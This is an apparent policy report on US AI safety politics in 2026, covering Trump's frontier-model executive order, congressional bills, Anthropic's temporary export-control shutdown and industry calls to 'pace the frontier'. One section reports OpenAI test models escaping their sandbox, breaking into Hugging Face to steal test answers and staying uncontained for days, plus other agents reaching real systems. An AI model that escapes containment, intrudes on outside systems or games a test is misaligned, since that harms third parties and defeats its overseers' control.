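The same government was fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. For a time, some officials were removing Anthropic's models from federal agencies while others were trying to get Mythos into them. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give CAISI early access to their models, in arrangements like those OpenAI and Anthropic had made with the same office under Biden.

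Senators noticed Mythos too, though it changed few of their proposals. Ted Cruz told Raw Story that advances in AI brought "very real downside risks", but he was still working on preemption. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, doubted that every company would have held a model back as Anthropic had. Josh Hawley pointed to a bill he and Richard Blumenthal had already introduced to have the Energy Department evaluate advanced AI, but admitted it was "pretty modest" (*Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*).

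### The order Trump postponed and then signed

By May the administration had drafted an executive order on testing frontier models, and it invited AI executives to watch Trump sign it on May 21. It cancelled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some guests were already in the air. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had recently left his job as White House AI adviser, phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on industry worries that voluntary review would turn into licensing, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also spoke to Trump, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the proposed system, according to Fortune (2026).

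Trump signed the order on June 2. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. One difference was the length of the review before release, which Fortune had described as up to 90 days and the signed order limits to 30.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is mostly about defending the government's own computers. Section 2 gives the military and the managers of national security systems 30 days to make cyber defence a priority. CISA must issue binding directives for civilian agencies and help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better tools. The Treasury must set up a clearinghouse to find software flaws and coordinate repairs, and companies may choose whether to join. Other clauses cover grant money and hiring, and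 all these duties fall on federal agencies.

Section 3, on frontier models, gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA then decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its model qualifies, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive it, and work with officials to choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and the section states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance.

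Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order doesn't mention biological weapons or loss of control. It doesn't name CAISI, and it names the Commerce Department only as one of several offices to consult.

Classification has an obvious justification, since a public test of hacking ability would show attackers which skills matter. But it means outsiders can't tell whether the NSA has set a sensible threshold or treated companies equally. Frazier and Rozenshtein worried that officials could use the choice of trusted partners to favor certain companies, though they thought the benefits outweighed that risk. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* argues that the order probably changes little in practice, because most leading developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models. In August the White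 House described the framework to a handful of companies, but it had not published the details when LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) covered it in September.

### OpenAI's blueprint and the House draft

On June 3 OpenAI released its own plan for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). It would eventually require developers to submit their most capable models to CAISI before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Large developers would also pay for a yearly independent audit, protect unreleased models from theft and report serious incidents involving deployed models. Congress would then override state laws on the same risks.

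OpenAI's blueprint gives most attention to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, and proposes that CAISI develop ways to measure it. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup of the blueprint with the same title, Khan (2026) points out that there is no agreed method for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control. She warns that Congress could override the state laws at once and then wait years for the federal tests meant to replace them. A week after OpenAI, Anthropic published a stricter proposal that would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

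Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released their 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents and accept audits. They would also have to hire private organisations, licensed by CAISI, to judge whether their precautions were adequate. CAISI's current budget is $15 million a year, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), and the draft would raise it to $100 million.

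| | Trump's order | OpenAI's blueprint | Obernolte–Trahan draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that volunteer | Developers of the most capable models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Main dangers | Cyberattacks | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, self-improvement | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control |
| Who examines models or precautions | NSA, Treasury and CISA | CAISI, plus private auditors | Private organisations licensed by CAISI, plus CAISI's own tests |
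| Power to stop a release | None | None | Courts could order compliance, but the duty to fix weak safeguards is unclear |
| State laws | Unaffected | Overridden on frontier safety | Overridden on model development for three years |

The draft borrowed much of its content from the states. Bullock (2026) notes in *Congress Should Do Something* that it copies some of SB 53's transparency provisions almost word for word. It would also let the Commerce Department set minimum standards for safety plans, which California cannot do. Bullock considered it the best federal framework proposed so far but opposed passing it as written, because it did not clearly require a company to improve precautions that an auditor found inadequate. He also feared that courts would read its ban on state laws "specifically regulating" AI development too broadly, since no earlier preemption statute uses that phrase.

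Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to Bullock, Trahan attributed her decision to Mythos. She told Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that the model had shown "in an instant" that AI came with enormous risk. The two offices negotiated for months, so some of the work probably began before April. Mythos may have persuaded her to finish a deal she was already considering. Congress had not passed the bill by December.

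### Eighteen days without Anthropic's best models

On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two new models, Mythos 5 and the publicly available Fable 5. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. The government believed someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and no worse than those of rival products, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. On June 30 the department lifted the last restrictions.

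Ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed licensing, his government had shown that it could take a model off the market. Its power to do so came from export-control laws that Congress had not written with AI models in mind. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process the government would deal with companies case by case through back channels. Supporters of regulation and opponents of state control could both object, since the department acted without public standards and Anthropic had no formal way to contest the evidence.

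### Models that broke out of their tests

The July attack on Hugging Face differed from what officials had seen in April because no person had directed it. OpenAI had lowered its models' guardrails for a cybersecurity test. Instead of solving the test, the models used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers. They were uncontained for more than four days. Hugging Face's staff had detected and disrupted the attack by the time OpenAI contacted them.

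OpenAI acknowledged its part on July 21 and a week later disclosed that the models had also got into accounts on other services. On August 4 the UK's AI Security Institute reported two more cases in which OpenAI's models had interacted with real outside accounts during tests. Anthropic began disclosing incidents on July 30, and by September 9 it had described four in which Claude models entered real systems during cybersecurity tests because they had been connected to the internet by mistake.

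None of June's proposals fitted the OpenAI case well. Trump's order covers models that a developer is preparing to share, and OpenAI said it had never meant to release the more capable of the two models it was testing. The blueprint's main evaluation would come before public release, and its incident reports would cover deployed models, although it also proposed outside checks on powerful systems used internally. The Obernolte–Trahan draft came closest, because its licensed assessors would continually judge a developer's precautions against loss of control.

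### What lawmakers did

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, and would let the Homeland Security Department order them to do so in an emergency (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). SB 1047 had contained a similar shutdown requirement but did not give the federal government the power to order a shutdown. Loss of control, which Mitt Romney's group had left out of its plan two years earlier, was now the reason for a bipartisan bill.

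The other responses were mostly letters. On July 31, Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House cybersecurity subcommittee, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, wrote jointly to OpenAI to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were troubled that the models had escaped and that OpenAI apparently had not noticed in real time.

Five Democratic senators, including Warner and Kirsten Gillibrand of New York, wrote to the administration on August 3. They supported action against misuse and "misalignment in the models themselves", and said that a proper process for evaluating frontier models required a statute (Office of Sen. Gillibrand (2026)). A week later 29 House members, all Democrats, sent Sam Altman a letter that asked 23 questions, requested that he publish the logs, and called for hearings and federal guardrails (Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026)).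 OpenAI replied without releasing the logs, and Rep. Casar called the answer insufficient on September 2.

Hawley opened an investigation the following week and chaired a hearing on September 30, which Altman declined to attend. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI would give China the lead. An investigation can embarrass a company and produce evidence for a later law, but OpenAI still had no new federal duties.

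### The employees' letter

On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools that would let people "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter proposed a policy, unlike the 2023 extinction statement, whose signers had included chief executives. The proposal was fairly cautious, since governments could build the tools without ever using them to slow development.

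The signatories knew the work first-hand, and many presumably held shares that a slowdown could make less valuable, so they were harder than their employers to accuse of seeking an advantage over competitors. The letter had little visible effect on Congress in those weeks. The three congressional letters sent between July 31 and August 10 all discuss the Hugging Face attack, but none mentions the employees' letter. Casar's group did ask whether OpenAI would keep pursuing self-improving AI before its safeguards were ready, which is close to the employees' concern. The idea of pacing became prominent in September, when chief executives took it up.

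### Did the incidents move officials?

Supporters of regulation often say that events changed politicians' minds in months, after years of argument had failed to. Comparing the same politicians' statements over time gives some support to this claim, but less than one would expect from the number of letters.

| | Earlier position | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| JD Vance | February 2025: the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" | Spring: told AI executives that models like Mythos could help attackers cripple small banks, hospitals and water plants |
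| Ted Cruz | May 2025: attacked European "command and control" | Spring: saw "very real downside risks" but still wanted preemption |
| Lori Trahan | Until May 2026: an ally of groups fighting preemption | June: would preempt states in return for the "strongest possible federal standard" |
| Ro Khanna | 2024: asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 | August: signed Casar's call for federal guardrails |
| Josh Hawley | May 2023: asked why people shouldn't just sue AI companies | September: "if you break it, you pay for it" |

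Vance changed most, although the account of his call is second-hand, from the Al Habtoor Research Centre. His warning, the bank meeting and Trump's order all came before the July attack, so the White House acted because of a demonstration of what a model could do, before any known accident. It acted only on cyberattacks, the danger Mythos had demonstrated. Bullock noted in July that Lutnick, whose department issued the June directive, had not publicly softened his scepticism about AI safety.

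In Congress, the July attack mainly gave people who already wanted rules an occasion to ask for them. Hawley had favoured liability for three years, and Khanna's opposition to a state law was compatible with wanting a federal one. Ogles and Moran are better evidence that the attack won new Republican support, but they are only two members. A researcher's resignation did more than the attack to prompt the serious Senate talks that began in September, according to people who described the talks to Semafor, so a warning could still have influence if it came from a surprising enough source.

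Lobbying explains some of the timing and much of the content. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg probably delayed the June order, which came back with a shorter review. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), a post dated July 15, shows that OpenAI was campaigning for federal rules modelled on state laws before its own models attacked anyone. But industry lobbyists were also active throughout 2025, when the administration was dismissing the same risks. Anthropic's April briefings were also a kind of lobbying, and they worked better than its earlier appeals because officials could see what the model did.

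The election is a weaker explanation for the sudden shift in April. Public concern about AI had hardly changed since 2023, so it can't account for the timing. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported that Trahan's compromise drew opposition from progressives in her own state. Trump may have had more to gain politically, since his poll numbers were falling and, days before he postponed the order, Steve Bannon and more than 60 of the president's allies had asked him for required testing.

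Politicians worried about China throughout, but drew opposite conclusions. Trump said he had postponed the order because it might get in the way of America's lead. The five Democratic senators thought the danger was the lack of clear rules, because customers who feared another sudden shutdown might switch to Chinese models. They could point to Hugging Face, which had used a Chinese model to investigate the attack after American models refused to help.

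## September to December 2026, when AI companies asked to be regulated

On September 8, 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought companies were developing AI irresponsibly and underestimating what it could do. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that he had also worked at OpenAI. He accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached 100 million people, but that number probably comes from X's view counter, which can count one person several times.

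Geoffrey Hinton and others had issued warnings on leaving AI companies before. Coxon also gave up his equity in Anthropic, according to Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, which is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, though not that he was right. More direct evidence on that point came from a former colleague with good reason to defend the company. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's alignment science, the research on getting models to do what people intend. In his reply, he called Coxon correct and said the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

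Coxon blamed competition. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," he told Mills. Within four days, two of the companies he had worked for made much the same argument and asked the government to address the problem.

### What OpenAI and Amodei asked for in September

OpenAI was the first to ask, on September 9. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. The rules would depend on what a model can do, and would apply to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" building the most capable systems, not to start-ups or small developers. He referred to OpenAI's June blueprint for most of the content. He also endorsed requiring a company to promptly tell the victim in writing if its model breaks into somebody else's systems during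 development or testing, a duty that the Hugging Face attack had made hard to oppose.

Lehane wanted governments to agree on when development should "slow or stop", but he did not say who would enforce a stop. He used "window" to mean the time before AI outgrows the institutions that are supposed to govern it. A window in John Kingdon's sense closes when politicians lose interest, which can happen much sooner.

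Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) followed on Saturday, September 12. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it had become good at helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. This is one executive's forecast, but his own company had also broken into real systems by mistake. He told every developer to act as if its own AI had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

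He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models as well as the finished product. Bank supervisors sometimes work this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
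2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He combined pressure on China with an offer. According to LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, the pressure consisted of chip export controls, a crackdown on Chinese developers who train models on the outputs of American models, and tighter security at American laboratories. He offered a deal to ban certain dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons, to test models before release, and to limit how fast AI may improve AI.

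Amodei insisted that pacing is not a pause, since companies would keep training models. He thought the pause the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. He wrote that studying the models of 2023 to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits his company, which spent those three years growing.

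Sam Altman agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the general direction (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). *AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and names one dissenter, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips. Unlike the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, the supporters endorsed something close to a policy, although Leicht complained two months later that "no one knows what that means" in practice (2026, *Putting Pacing Into Practice*).

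### How politicians answered

In Ireland the day after the essay came out, President Trump blamed the warnings on "a lot of negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen", and added, "Whoever wins AI wins" (Basu, *Washington's AI paralysis*, 2026). On Monday he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

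The last claim is partly true. In June, Trump's administration had used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market for eighteen days. But no federal statute required developers to test a model or report losing control of one, and Trump's June order disclaimed any power to license models. The Obama White House had said in 2016 that the danger was decades away. Trump went further and said it would never come, when the people building the technology were saying it was close.

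Speaker Mike Johnson took a milder position. On NBC's "Meet the Press" on September 13, he said he would call the House back to vote on AI rules "if we had the solution", and proposed a summit of Trump, congressional leaders and the heads of the laboratories. Two days later he told reporters that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated and that the companies didn't need the government to slow them down. "They can self-police, they can self-regulate," he said. He ruled out a moratorium because "we will lose our edge to China". These two positions are hard to reconcile, because the country would lose the same edge if the leading companies took his advice and slowed down voluntarily.

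Some Republicans disagreed openly. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had cast the only vote for the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, objected to the word "hoax". He wanted the industry to start "a kind of Manhattan Project" to work out its own rules, some of which Congress could write into law with consequences for companies that broke them. Tillis was retiring, so he had little to fear from the president. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally and the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, a swing state, took a bigger risk when he said Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development" until government could catch up. He is the clearest case of a Republican changing position because of the companies' appeals, although as a candidate he had no vote in Congress.

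The Senate's Republican leaders did not endorse Trump's language and promised little. John Thune, the majority leader, was working on a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and said he would see whether it "gets any traction". According to Roll Call, his deputy, John Barrasso, did not think any proposal was far enough along to get a vote.

Democrats agreed that the matter was urgent but not on what to do about it. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, urged lawmakers to act and called his members together on September 15 to discuss how. Barack Obama was privately pressing the party to make AI a top priority. He told Democrats with presidential ambitions to develop a "very clear plan", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had already proposed a ban on superintelligence, but few of their colleagues supported it.

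Several senators seemed to doubt that Congress would act more than they doubted that AI was dangerous. Mark Warner said Congress never did anything "until we have a holy heck moment". Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed the things Congress had failed to finish, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Jon Ossoff, who was running for re-election in Georgia, told a rally that "the crushing weakness of our politics" filled people with dread.

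By Kingdon's conditions, OpenAI was only partly right that the window was open. Most of the politicians who spoke that week accepted that there was a problem, and specialists had drafted several proposals, but no leader had enough votes, and the president would have to sign whatever passed. Basu thought a consensus on federal rules was almost unimaginable that year and probably until early 2029. On September 29 the companies instead signed a voluntary accord at the White House, which was roughly what Johnson had suggested.

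### What Trump and Xi said, and what nobody wrote down

Trump was more willing to discuss limits with China than with Congress. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei praised the hotline in a footnote to his next essay.

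The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific agreement that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

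Without a text, nobody can say what the leaders agreed to. An officer is "involved" in each decision whether approving a hundred targets an hour from a software-generated list or spending a day on a single target. The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on nuclear weapons at least specified the decision it covered. Neither "joint guardrails" nor "human control" specifies anything a developer in either country must do.

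The talks still matter for the argument about the race with China. Opponents of regulation have long said that China would never accept limits, and the Chinese government was now publicly calling for human control of AI. Such calls are easy for a government to make, so they are weak evidence about what China would sign. Trump's remarks may have more effect at home, because a Republican senator who wants guardrails can now quote the president. Trump could reply, without contradicting himself, that he supports limits only if they also bind China.

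### The appeals of November 30

On November 30, four years to the day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the companies again asked to be regulated. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a federal law. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes capability limits for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, told Axios that there was "no path forward without regulation".

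| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
|---|---|---|
| What would slow development | A wait before a much stronger model may help build the next one; no passing of capability thresholds without matching safeguards | Limits on capability relative to people, which can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve |
| How to judge a model | Company risk assessments, mandatory outside tests, evaluators inside the company | Perplexity as a shared measure; proof of sufficient safeguards at each threshold |
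| Who could stop it | The government, through a defined administrative process | Not specified |
| Form | Federal law for companies at or near the frontier | Limits that laboratories agree on and share |

Amodei's outline is the more detailed. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes its main provisions. A company would have to assess a new frontier model's risks every time it began training the model or using it internally, which matters because the Hugging Face attack happened before any release. Government agencies or organisations they license would test the models. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

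The newest part of Amodei's proposal would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. The wait would give people some time to find out what was wrong with a model before it shaped the next one. Amodei was trying to draw a line between two uses of AI. He did not want to ban companies from using it to write code and filter data, as they already do, but he thought no company should allow a model to build its successor with no human involved, which might one day be possible.

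Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, highlights two more of Amodei's positions and agrees with both, though he is often critical of Anthropic. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wants people to keep their existing right to sue, so a company that followed every federal rule could still have to pay for harm it caused carelessly.

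Lifland, who works on forecasts at the AI Futures Project, welcomed most of the outline but thought it far too weak. His group assumed, generously, that the wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement. They estimated that it would then delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland stressed that these numbers, which depend on disputed guesses about how much AI speeds up research, are uncertain. Still, a rule that postpones each model by a fixed period can delay progress by only a limited amount. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, more than America's lead over China allows, so he would pause AI research and try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

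Altman and Brockman wrote less about enforcement and more about the goal. They said OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than lose human control over the future, and warned that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if nobody could understand it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes their two principles: "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and a requirement to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. He calls this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

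In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

Their proposed measure, perplexity, shows how well a model predicts text. To compute it, a tester takes the probability the model gave to each word that actually came next, averages the logarithms of those probabilities, reverses the sign and takes the exponential:

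perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(next word) )

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. OpenAI calls perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ". It takes little compute to calculate and is harder to dispute than most tests. But it only measures prediction, and two models with the same score can differ greatly in how well they break into computers, because developers add many such skills in later training. Perplexity alone also can't show how far a model is ahead of people, who are worse than language models at guessing the next word.

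### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chaired the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argued that it would impose costs that a company has to pay whatever its size. "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb," he wrote, especially if they sell a single family of models. He said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

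Suppose risk assessments, audits and resident evaluators cost a developer $30 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.06% of it on them, while a start-up with $30 million in revenue would have to spend all of it. If a law imposed these requirements on everyone who builds or adapts a model, it would leave the market to a few large companies, even if nobody intended that, and those companies would have a strong incentive to ask for the law.

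The usual reply is that the law can include a threshold. SB 53 and the Obernolte–Trahan draft put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and the same $30 million would be at most 6 percent of that revenue. Amodei's outline covers only companies at or near the frontier, and Lehane's covers only a handful. A firm that adapts a model to sort a hospital's invoices would have no duties under any of them. Sacks's point about small custom models therefore mostly doesn't apply to these proposals, though it would apply to a badly drafted law.

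Thresholds only partly answer Sacks's argument. A challenger that raised enough money to catch up with Anthropic would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Thresholds also exempt small models that can be dangerous, a gap Gavin Newsom objected to in SB 1047. Lowering the threshold to close that gap would bring in smaller companies and strengthen Sacks's argument.

A better version of the charge is that if every company has to wait 90 days, the one in front stays in front. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that when Amodei asked for a slower pace, Anthropic was ahead and about to sell shares to the public. Amodei himself had written that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That could be an honest attempt to reassure his competitors or a description of what Anthropic stood to gain. But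 Karpf, who agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, drew the opposite conclusion from Sacks and asked why the industry should be allowed to police itself. Suspicion of the companies' motives can justify strict rules written by somebody else as well as it can justify having no rules.

### Why the companies don't just slow down

In September, Sacks also gave the companies a simpler answer: they should slow themselves down. Johnson repeated it, and some people outside the administration agreed. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, made the point sarcastically, wishing that Altman knew someone who could do something about it.

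The companies reply that none of them can stop alone. Suppose five are about equally close to a dangerous capability and one stops for a year. The other four carry on, so the public faces nearly the same danger at nearly the same time, and the company that stopped loses customers and staff to them. Each company can sincerely prefer that all five stop and still refuse to go first. Musk had made the same argument to the governors in 2017. Johnson's alternative, in which the companies police themselves together, raises antitrust problems because competitors who agree to hold back products can look like a cartel. This is presumably part of what Amodei meant when he wrote that some coordination needed government support.

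The reply is sound for a long pause, but companies have managed short ones. Constantin reports that OpenAI says it suspended work on its strongest models in September, "at a real competitive cost", because an agent escaped from a training environment. In November, according to Parekh, Anthropic announced that it would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, move more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and hold back general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. It also said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

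So Sacks is right that a company can slow down somewhat, but only by about as much as its lead allows. Amodei considered six weeks a lot, because American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. In Lifland's model, the six-week delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks that is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's 14 days are also far short of the 60 to 90 that Amodei wants the law to require. This behavior fits both a company caught in a race and one that wants to look careful without giving up much.

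### How to tell whether the companies mean it

Sincere and cynical companies would both ask for regulation, so the request is little evidence of sincerity. Support for rules that would hurt the company is better evidence. Amodei's outline does fairly well by that test, since it would let the government block Anthropic's own models and leave the company open to lawsuits and stricter state laws. It also reverses Anthropic's position from 2024, when the company was among the critics whose objections led Scott Wiener to amend his California bill so that the state could not seek large penalties before any harm or imminent threat.

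OpenAI's record is more mixed. In September Lehane endorsed four California bills and admitted that the company had not previously supported some of them. By his description, one sets standards for AI auditors, one creates a process for approving independent assessors, and one requires companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. Only the fourth, on chatbots for children and teenagers, would place substantial duties on OpenAI. The legislature had already passed all four, so the endorsement could influence only the governor. Lehane did not say whether Congress should override state laws, which OpenAI had proposed in June.

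A company's positions on particular clauses would reveal more than its essays, as Leicht suggests when he writes that it is easy to say you would like to pace the frontier and much harder to defend a mechanism for doing it. The most useful documents would be the amendments a company sends to a committee, especially on penalties, the power to block a model and preemption, but outsiders seldom see them. Federal lobbying reports list the bills a company worked on and what it spent, but not which side it took, and the reports for the last quarter of 2026 are not due until January 20, 2027. A company can also praise a bill while a trade association it funds works against it, or while its executives give money to candidates who would block it.

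Share prices are a poor guide. Anthropic's shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 in the week before the second essay, and rose about 8 percent, to $98.85, in early trading on the day it appeared. Investors may have thought the plan would protect Anthropic from competitors, the delays were too short to matter, or a safer company was worth more. They may also have doubted that Congress would pass any of the plan, since Congress had passed nothing in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay.

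## Why federal AI safety bills stalled in autumn 2026

Members of Congress had already drafted several sets of rules when the companies began asking for them in September, and six proposals drew most of the attention. Senators Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz had not published their draft when their talks stalled, so accounts of it depend on people close to the negotiations. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist on the main duty the draft would impose. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that it would override state AI laws.

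| Proposal | Main requirement | Who would enforce it | Effect on state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz draft | Take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm (a duty of care) | Commerce secretary, who could ask for proof; power to block unsafe models | Overrides state AI laws |
| Obernolte–Trahan bill (FRONTIER Act) | Published safety plans, audits and incident reports; licensed outside assessors for the largest developers | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Overrides state rules on three subjects |
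| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | Put advanced models through federal tests, including for loss of control | Energy Department | None reported |
| Lieu–Moran bill (AI Kill Switch Act) | Keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down a system | Homeland Security Department | None reported |
| Democrats' safety board bill | Give the board access to a model 45 days before release | A new AI safety board | None reported |
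| Sanders–Casar bill | No superintelligence; a pause in advanced AI development | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | None reported |

At least four of the six bills would let a federal official stop a model in some circumstances. Neither Trump's June order nor OpenAI's June blueprint includes that power. The sponsors chose five different enforcers, and the choice of enforcer largely decides which congressional committees write and oversee the law.

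The oldest bill is Hawley–Blumenthal, from September 2025. Under it, a developer that refused to take part in the Energy Department's tests could not release its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The department runs the laboratories that look after the country's nuclear weapons, so it already employs people cleared to study dangerous technology. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was doing some testing informally, and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

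### What Obernolte and Trahan introduced

The FRONTIER Act is the most detailed of the bipartisan bills. Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and two more sponsors from each party introduced it on July 23, two days after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face attack. One sponsor, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, called the attack "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Obernolte's office. The sponsors took comments on their June draft for seven weeks and kept only the parts that concern the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases.

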